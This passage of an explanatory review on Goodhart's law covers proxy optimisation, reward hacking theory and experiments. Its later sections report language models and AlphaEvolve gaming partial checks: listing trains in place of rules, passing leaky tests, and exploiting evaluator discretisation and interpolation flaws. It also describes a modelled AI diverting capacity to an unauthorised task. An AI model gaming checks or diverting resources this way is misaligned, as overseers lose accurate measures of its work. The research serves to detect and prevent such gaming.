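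The two papers use the same words differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi define strong Goodhart as the average true value going to its minimum, and weak Goodhart as its staying below its maximum by some fixed amount. They add a *benign* kind, in which the correlation goes to zero but the true value still goes to its maximum. The last column follows from those definitions:

| True value and error | Average true value under strong selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
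|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform, with independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform, with independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential, with power-law errors that are large when the true value is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

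The first row shows why correlation alone can be a poor guide to whether stronger selection helps. The correlation among the top scores goes to zero mainly because those scores are nearly equal, and stronger selection still improves the result.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong kind is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. These theorems alone don't establish that. The cases where the true value collapses depend on specially chosen relations between error and true value, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice.

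### Scores that stop at zero

All these limits assume that the score can grow without bound, so the threshold can always rise. A violation count cannot go below zero, so a search that reaches zero cannot use the count to select any further.

The share of zero-violation answers that are correct then depends on the ratio of wrong to right candidates in the zero set, weighted by how often the search ends at each one. If p(x) is the probability that the search ends at candidate x, this share is the sum of p(x) over the correct set divided by the sum over the whole zero set.

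If a Sudoku program started from an empty grid, ignored the boxes and reached all Latin squares equally often, it would return a valid grid about once in 828,000 runs. If its moves made each valid grid 1,000 times as likely as each invalid one, it would return a valid grid about once in 829 runs.

Every correct candidate has a count of zero, so if we take the lowest count among n random candidates, the chance of getting a correct one rises with n and levels off at the share of zero-count candidates that are correct. The average distance from a solution can still increase, as in the chain of 100 equal variables.

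### Best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n* selection draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Unlike a violation count, a graded score may not put all the correct answers in its top grade, and then accuracy can fall as n grows. Suppose a judge grades answers like this:

| Grade | Share of all answers | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 10% |
| Good | 39% | 60% |
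| Poor | 60% | 10% |

A single random answer is correct about 30% of the time. The best of eight is correct 55% of the time, because eight answers usually include a "good" one but rarely an "excellent" one. The best of 100 is correct only 28% of the time, and the best of 500 about 10%. Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of answers grows, accuracy approaches the share of top-grade answers that are correct.

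This decline can happen only if answers with some higher score are less likely to be correct than answers with a lower one. Otherwise, increasing n may stop improving accuracy but never lowers it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the rise and fall well known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large *reward model*, a model that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored those answers with the large model.

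They measured the strength of selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The large model's score followed roughly d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. This curve rises to a peak and then falls, but slowly, because d grows slowly with n. If the peak is at n = 100, the formula returns to its starting level only at about n = 5 million.

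These curves come from models available in 2022, and the "true" score was itself the output of a model. The formula was fitted to those experiments, so we can't assume every score has such a peak. Later work gives more general conditions. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the average reward from best-of-n may not grow with n if the model's own answers have limited coverage of the good ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong answers, best-of-n approaches the same limit as drawing answers until one passes a threshold, as that threshold rises. They also prove that, under weak assumptions, best-of-n is less accurate than this method for the same amount of computation.

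The same scoring method can also do well on one set of questions and badly on another. Iyengar tested best-of-n with Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect judges. On MATH-500, this method selected a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by individual judges. On GPQA, it selected a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection with a single call to one judge.

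## When does a rising score make the true result worse?

Raising a perfectly accurate score can make the true result worse if doing so takes resources from something the score leaves out. Suppose a workshop divides 100 hours between making parts (a hours) and inspecting them (b hours). Both have diminishing returns, and the true value is √a + √b, but the manager scores the workshop on a alone.

| Hours making parts (the score) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
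|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours inspecting | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| True value | 10 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 10 |

If the workshop starts at 20 hours, raising the score improves the true value until the split is even at 50 hours and lowers it after that. At a = 20, moving one hour from inspecting to making adds about 0.11 to the value and subtracts about 0.06. At a = 80, the same move adds about 0.06 and subtracts about 0.11. The decline beyond 50 hours is an example of *Goodhart divergence*, in which improving the proxy further leaves the true objective unchanged or makes it worse.

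This doesn't depend on random error, so it doesn't matter whether errors have heavy tails, and measuring *a* more precisely wouldn't help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the problem is closely related to principal–agent models in economics, where someone designs incentives for an agent whose actions they can't fully observe.

### Where the search starts

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* examines when this kind of harm is likely. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength, and a smaller mould increases the number but reduces the size.

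If a factory's mould has a random size, it is as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking a mould that makes giant useless nails improves both number and size. According to the post, pushing up the number of nails from a random starting point should therefore do no harm, at least at first. But on this account, real factories don't start at random, because everyone quickly agrees to improvements that make nothing else worse. These improvements lead to a *Pareto optimum*, where no measure can improve without another getting worse. From there, pushing up the number of nails must harm size or strength.

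In the workshop, every split that uses all 100 hours is a Pareto optimum. Raising the score from 20 hours immediately reduces inspection, but the true value keeps rising until a = 50. As the post also points out, reducing one measure doesn't necessarily reduce the true value. But if the manager raises the score to 100, the true value falls to 10, the lowest for any full split.

Now suppose the workshop starts with 20 hours on each task and 60 idle hours, for a value of 8.9. It can raise the score to 80 using only the idle hours, and the value rises to 13.4. After that, it must take every extra hour from inspection, and the value falls to 10, which is still higher than at the start.

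Slack doesn't always give this protection. If we choose the starting point at random from all pairs with a total of at most 100 hours, then two-thirds of the time the initial value is above 10. In those cases, maximising the score leaves the workshop worse off than at the start. So harm begins sooner when the starting point is a Pareto optimum, but optimising for long enough can also cause harm from other starting points.

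The post offers no data on how close real systems are to a Pareto optimum. Its argument seems plausible for quantities that managers already track, but it is weaker for those that nobody measures, since people can't agree on an improvement they can't see, even if it has no downside.

### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result that holds for any starting point. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. The true utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. A resource constraint limits the attributes, and raising any of them uses more of the resource. A robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

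If the state settles, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This isn't always harmful. If the workshop must spend at least 60 hours inspecting, the score stops at 40 and the value rises from 13.4 to 14.1. If the minimum is 20 hours, the value ends where it started, and with a lower minimum it ends below 13.4.

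The main theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*. Here this roughly means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, completely optimising any proxy of this kind drives utility to or below any chosen level, however low, as long as the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. When the condition fails, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

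A small example shows what the compactness condition does. Let a and b be any numbers whose total is at most 0, both starting at 0, and let the proxy be a. If the utility is a + b, raising a by 10 and lowering b by 10 leaves the utility unchanged, as does moving each by 10,000. The compactness condition fails here, and a low minimum value for b does no harm.

If the utility is 2 − 2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ instead, the condition holds. Raising a to 10 adds almost 1, while lowering b to −10 subtracts 1,023. With a floor of −1 for b, the total loss is only 0.5. The result therefore depends on compactness, which ensures that the trade eventually lowers utility overall. The floor limits how far the trade can go, and so how large the loss can be.

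Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility it provides per unit of resource. Suppose the utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each additional unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed positive amount of resource. Then compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as that attribute grows.

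The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. If none can be negative, the highest total utility is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement gives each of them about 7.1 and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total utility eventually falls below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

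The theorem assumes that the robot's only objective is the proxy and that it optimises the proxy completely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) relaxes the first assumption in a model of a firm with fixed AI capacity. Its AI agent values the firm's expected profit as well as a proxy score from an unauthorised task. Each extra unit of score takes more capacity than the last, so the agent stops diverting capacity when the profit lost by diverting more would outweigh the gain in score. In this model, the agent can still do some useful work even though the owner can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

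### Hackable rewards

A proxy can cause this problem without leaving out a whole attribute. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies could never make the true result worse. They work with reinforcement learning, where a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward, and *unhackable* if no such change exists.

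In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot just chooses a set of rooms to clean. It sometimes gives equal scores to sets with different true rewards, but it never reverses their order.

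This proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums both vary across policies but rank them differently, changing those frequencies in some direction raises one sum and lowers the other. When every small change of policy is possible, the robot can move in that direction. Allowing only nearly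 optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

By contrast, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, it always has an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor gives every policy the same score. To find one, we can gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, and stop before their order reverses.

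The same definition applies to the finite set of candidates in a combinatorial search. If the true objective is closeness to the solution of a Sudoku puzzle, the violation count is hackable, because a swap can remove two violations while making a correct cell wrong. A yes-or-no test for the solution is unhackable, because it ranks the solution above every other grid and ranks all the others equally. But that gives a search almost no guidance, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily a good one.

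The definition is also strict because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that no training process would find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and suggest that later work weight each reversal by its probability.

### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains when an optimiser reaches a point where raising the score makes the true result worse. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

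Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward is how far it lies along that direction. The difference between two reward functions is the angle between their directions, measured after removing any part that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

We can see how the true reward rises and then falls in a single choice between three options. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0, and the true rewards are 4, 9 and 2. The possible policies form a triangle, and the angle between the two rewards is about 55 degrees. Steepest ascent on the proxy takes the following path from the random policy:

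| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 | 5 |
| At the edge | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

On the first part of the path, probability moves from C to both A and B, which improves both rewards. The path turns at the edge because the probability of C can't go below zero. After that, the proxy can rise only if probability moves from B to A, which lowers the true reward.

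In general, a path that starts inside the polytope improves the true reward at first if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that lies along that side, which may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each new side, and the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance each time, so later steps are riskier.

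Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They made the proxies by mixing each true reward with a second random reward in various proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases across 30,400 data points. With their main training method, zero optimisation gives a uniformly random policy, so the result fits the view in *Constructing Goodhart* that random starts usually show no effect. The percentage depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design. It also includes any fall from the peak, even if the final policy is still better than the initial one.

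### Early stopping and its cost

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. If the sum is larger, some reward within θ of the proxy would fall. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first step where

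(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the three-option example, the proxy's direction has a length of 7.5. With θ at 55 degrees, the right-hand side is 6.1. The proxy rises by 7.5 per unit of distance on the first part of the path, which is above 6.1, but by only 1.4 along the edge. The rule therefore stops when the path reaches the edge, where the true reward is highest.

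It would also stop there if the true rewards were 9, 5 and 1. The angle would then be only 19 degrees, and continuing along the edge would raise the true reward from 7.2 to 9. Even a designer who knew the exact angle would lose a fifth of the available reward. The rule allows the second step only if θ is below 11 degrees, because it has to be safe for every true reward that the designer can't rule out.

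The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer's value for θ is too small, the rule may do no better than full optimisation of the proxy.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The stopping rule is a counterexample if someone can obtain a reliable bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. This seems feasible for a narrow task but much harder for a system whose future situations no expert has seen.

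### Correlation under a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines proxies relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

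One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy trained to maximise speed uses the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps of a highway. This raises the average speed by keeping highway traffic moving freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never finish their commutes.

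Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. Let D be the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

(G − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

The new policy is therefore guaranteed to be an improvement if G is greater than √((1 − r²)D). For example, suppose a program keeps only the top-scoring fraction p of a base model's answers, so that D = 1/p − 1. If the correlation r is 0.8 and the scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top 20% gives a G of 1.40, which is above the threshold of 1.20, so an improvement is guaranteed. Keeping the top 10% gives a G of 1.76, just below the threshold of 1.80, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.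 For the top 1%, G is 2.67 and the threshold is 5.97.

The result can still improve without the guarantee. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the top 1% would still be about 2.1 standard deviations better than average. The bound covers the worst case, in which the new policy selects exactly the outcomes with the lowest true rewards.

The bound gives no guarantee once the new policy does something the base policy never does. The correlation is an average over the base policy's behaviour, so it doesn't restrict rewards elsewhere, and D is infinite. If the base policy takes the action very rarely, D is finite but can be very large. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and commuting time in normal driving is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

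Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy reward to keep a new policy near the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in units that differ between rows. Higher is better. The language-model row follows the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a large reward model providing the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
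|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone produced worse results than the base policy in all five environments, and adding the penalty reversed this. But most of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results don't show how common reward hacking is. They also use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward in each environment, and a designer normally wouldn't have the true reward to make that choice.

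The penalty has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. In the insulin simulator, a patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range even if the policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Penalising only the difference in actions did not improve on the base policy there.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation. With the same symbols, they show that the true gain is at least

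rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 2, this gives 0.20, compared with 0.19 from the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive only when G exceeds √((1 − r²)D), so the newer one guarantees a larger improvement but not in any additional cases. Liu and colleagues use the worst case as a training objective, and their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method in all the environments they tested. They also confirm that the worst case has no limit for behaviour that never occurs under the reference policy.

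*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking but corrects the proxy. It proves that the best policy for the corrected reward is no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability because the true reward may still fall during training, but an imperfect proxy can meet it.

### When divergence cannot occur

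A proxy can be safe when a decision affects the result only through that proxy. In the nail factory, buying another machine changes the value of the output only by changing the number of nails. If more nails are always worth more, the number of nails is a safe score for comparing machines, though a bad one for comparing moulds. *Constructing Goodhart* calls such a quantity a bottleneck, because every path from the decision to the result passes through it.

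Holding the omitted attributes constant has the same effect. If the workshop keeps inspection at 80 hours and may use only idle time to make more parts, the extra hours can only help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for their model, using a proxy that equals the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. But a designer who has forgotten an attribute can't easily tell a robot to keep it constant.

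They also prove that a proxy can be safe for small changes even if the omitted attributes change. The proxy must include the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot must not waste resources it takes from the other attributes. In the workshop, the hours spent making parts are a safe score as long as they stay below 50. Above 50, inspection has the higher sensitivity, so the manager should score inspection instead.

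A combinatorial search ends at a correct answer if the proxy is sound and the search reaches the proxy's best possible value, even if some moves along the way undo correct cells. If the search stops just short of that value, its result can be far from every correct answer.

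## What happens when AI systems are optimised against partial checks?

If a partial check supplies the reward, training can make a model more often give wrong answers that pass the check, just as a local search can end at a wrong grid with no violations. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found different amounts of harm from this. The harm depends largely on whether the model can learn one way of passing that works on many tasks.

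### Partial credit for puzzles

A language model new to a kind of puzzle may get every answer wrong, and an all-or-nothing reward then gives it nothing to learn from. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a group has no effect on training if all its answers get the same reward.

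Partial credit breaks such ties. In *Countdown*, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 43, 9 × 5 − 2 is a correct answer. A reward scheme might give 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a wrong one that uses each given number once, and 0 for anything else. A reward of 1 guarantees a correct answer. Among wrong expressions, the reward depends only on which numbers are used, so 9 × 5 + 2 and 2 + 5 + 9 both earn 0.1, although the first misses the target by 4 and the second by 27.

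The small size of this credit does not make its effect small. The table gives the advantages in three groups of eight answers:

| Rewards in the group | Advantage at reward 1 | Advantage at reward 0.1 | Advantage at reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.1, seven 0 | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 1, seven 0 | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| One 1, three 0.1, four 0 | 2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |

When no answer in the group is correct, a wrong expression that earns 0.1 for using the right numbers gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. Once a correct answer appears, training makes the expressions that earned 0.1 less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a credit of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a full reward.

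Partial credit can also favour a method that always fails over one that sometimes succeeds. A method that always writes a wrong expression with the right numbers scores 0.1 per attempt. One that finds the target 8% of the time and otherwise misuses the numbers averages 0.08, so training may discourage the only method that ever works.

A trainer who has the solution to a Sudoku puzzle can reward a model for the share of cells that match it. If the puzzle has only one solution, this score is sound and guiding, but it can still look high when the model has done little work. In Baker's tutorial puzzle, copying the 30 clues scores 37%, and filling the other cells with random digits raises the average score to 44%.

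A trainer who doesn't have the solution to a Sudoku can reward the share of rows, columns and boxes that contain no repeated digit. As with any score based on repeated digits, a full score guarantees the correct grid only if every cell is filled and the original clues are unchanged.

These two kinds of credit can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Swapping the two digits that are rarest among the clues throughout the solution of a 17-clue Sudoku gives a grid with 18 wrong cells but no repeated digits. That grid scores 78% for matching cells and 100% for obeying the rules. A grid with one wrong cell scores 99% for matching cells but only 89% for the rules, because the wrong digit creates a repeat in its row, column and box. Counting the clues as 17 further checks doesn't guarantee that the grid with one wrong cell scores higher. It passes 41 of the 44 checks if that cell isn't a clue,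 and the grid with 18 wrong cells passes at least 41.

In a tiling puzzle, a trainer can reward the share of tiles that the model places without overlaps. A full score means the puzzle is solved, but a model with a nearly full score may still be far from a solution. Suppose 20 dominoes have to cover a loop of 40 squares, numbered in order. A model that leaves squares 1 and 20 empty can place 19 dominoes and score 95%. The last domino doesn't fit because the empty squares aren't next to each other, and the model would have to move nine of the other dominoes to reach the nearest complete covering.

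Matching a stored solution avoids this problem, but it penalises other correct answers, and a tiling puzzle or a Countdown target often has several.

Giving a model partial credit for its reasoning can be worse than giving none. A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer. In an experiment by Agrawal that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training with these scores as the reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 71% to 31%. Agrawal avoided the problem by using the scores only when every answer in a group had failed the ordinary check, which is when an all-or-nothing reward gives no information.

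### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts answers of the wrong kind. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to explain the labels with a general rule written in a logic programming language. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

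The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing an answer with a stored rule would reject many correct answers. The verifier instead applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right labels. This check also accepts an answer that only states "train 0 goes east", which contains no rule and doesn't help label any other train.

Some models did this. GPT-5 mini answered one puzzle by listing the ten eastbound trains. GPT-5 answered another with what looked like a rule but named particular cars, saying that a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that the second answer reflects pressure to conceal the shortcut. The evidence for this is weak because the label check also accepts the plain list, so disguising it earns no extra reward.

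Helff and colleagues detect both forms by renaming all the trains and cars, leaving colours and other attributes unchanged, and applying the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that depends on the name "train 0" fails. They call an answer a *shortcut* if it passes the label check on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the answer, so it also works for models whose weights and reasoning are private.

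They ran it on 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The table gives some of the results for the 250 hardest, and the last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
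| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | about 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | about 60% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

With only the label check, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about 77% of these puzzles instead of 3%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The eight models they classify as trained without it produced no shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models trained with it or GPT-5 mini at low effort. Their classification of OpenAI's models relies on presumed training methods. In a closer comparison between two 32B OLMo models, OLMo-3.1 produced 13 shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3, which had the same kind of training for less time, produced none.

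The paper also suggests that models may spend extra reasoning on finding shortcuts. According to the counts for the four levels, GPT-5 mini produced 83 more shortcuts at high effort than at low effort. But it also solved about 250 more puzzles with a proper rule, so most of the benefit was real.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the verifier. One copy's reward came from the label check on the original puzzle, and the other's came from the check on the renamed puzzle. The researchers tracked both scores in each run, each out of 10.

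In the run with the ordinary label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. This is Goodhart divergence, although the true result did not fall. In the run with renaming, the scores stayed together throughout. Each verifier had only one run, so the size and timing of the gap could differ in other runs, but the contrast supports the view that the label check caused the shortcuts.

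The renaming check is still partial. An answer could list the complete description of every eastbound train, including the colour and length of each car, instead of the trains' names. This answer would survive renaming as long as no westbound train fits one of the descriptions, yet it may be no more general than a list of names. Both verifiers would accept it, so a small gap between their scores doesn't rule out such answers.

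### Leaky test suites

Software tests are also partial checks, because they run a program on only some inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how gaps in tests affect training. The study used the MBPP programming tasks, which have about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model. Of those that passed the original tests, 15% failed the additional ones.

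Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model, on 250 of the tasks. In five runs, programs earned reward by passing the original tests, and in another five by passing the additional tests. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang's main criterion, fixed in advance, was that the leaky tests would count as harmless on average if training with them lowered the score on 292 tasks outside the training set by less than 1.5 percentage points and the share of false positives did not grow.

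Both conditions held. The models trained on the additional tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 on the difference. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is not a clear trend. However, the leaky tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, so anyone who looked only at that score would have overestimated the model's progress.

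The result is less reassuring because neither version learned much. Both improved on the untrained model by only about two points on the 292 tasks, so a loss of 1.5 points would have removed most of the gain. Even the upper limit of 0.75 points is about a third of that gain. But two smaller models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta, also stayed within the margin. The DeepSeek model's overall verdict was mixed only because its share of false positives fell, while the criterion required no trend.

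Zhang also predicted where the false positives would occur. The share of leaky passes among the 16 initial programs for a task closely matched the share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that showed a leak before training, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks. (Fuzzing, which tries a verifier on many generated answers, is another way to look for leaks before training.)

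A correct program can fail the additional tests, because those tests contain errors too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. The figure was 69% under the first set of rules for judging them, and it fell as Zhang found more programs that had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit.

These wrong programs earned reward throughout training but did not become more common, partly because of how GRPO compares answers. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same reward, and training doesn't favour either. It favours wrong programs over correct ones only when, by chance, every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program.

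The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 persistent sources of false positives, counting only programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. For nine of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Training changed how often these outputs appeared among accepted programs, but it doesn't seem to have taught the models new mistakes. In new 800-step runs with the two smaller models, the share of false positives still did not grow. That evidence is good for the DeepSeek model but weak for Meta's, where a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected.

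The contrast with the train puzzles probably comes from whether a model can reuse a shortcut. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same method on the others. A wrong program that passes three tests on one MBPP task usually doesn't help with the next task. The studies also differ in model size and problem type, so this explanation needs a direct test.

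### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

A system can find loopholes even if nobody trains it on the faulty score. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write programs. An evaluator scores each program, and the models then revise the best ones. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the programs searched for an object such as a function, a graph or an arrangement of points.

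Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator tested only a discrete version of a condition that has to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. For example, x² − x + 0.15 is positive at every whole number but equals −0.1 at x = ½.

Numerical integration caused similar trouble. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve proposed functions whose scores depended on integrals that the evaluator could only approximate. AlphaEvolve eventually found highly irregular functions that made the approximation fail and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step sizes. A program can integrate those exactly, so the restriction removes the loophole by changing the search space rather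 than the score.

Another loophole came from drawing straight lines between correct results. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a large graph can have for a given edge density, which is the share of vertex pairs joined by an edge. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

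Every point came from a valid graph, but the straight lines between the points passed through combinations of edge and triangle density that no graph can have. The lowest possible triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2, and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway between, at 7/12, a straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut below the true curve as much as possible. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the area was smaller than the known optimum. An unsolved problem may have no known optimum to compare against.

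They fixed it using the proven result that the minimum triangle density can rise at most three times as fast as the edge density. The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and scores the area under all of these lines. With only the two points above, the value at 7/12 is now 0.222, well above the true minimum. The score therefore no longer includes results that no graph can achieve, and the search can improve it only by finding better graphs. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

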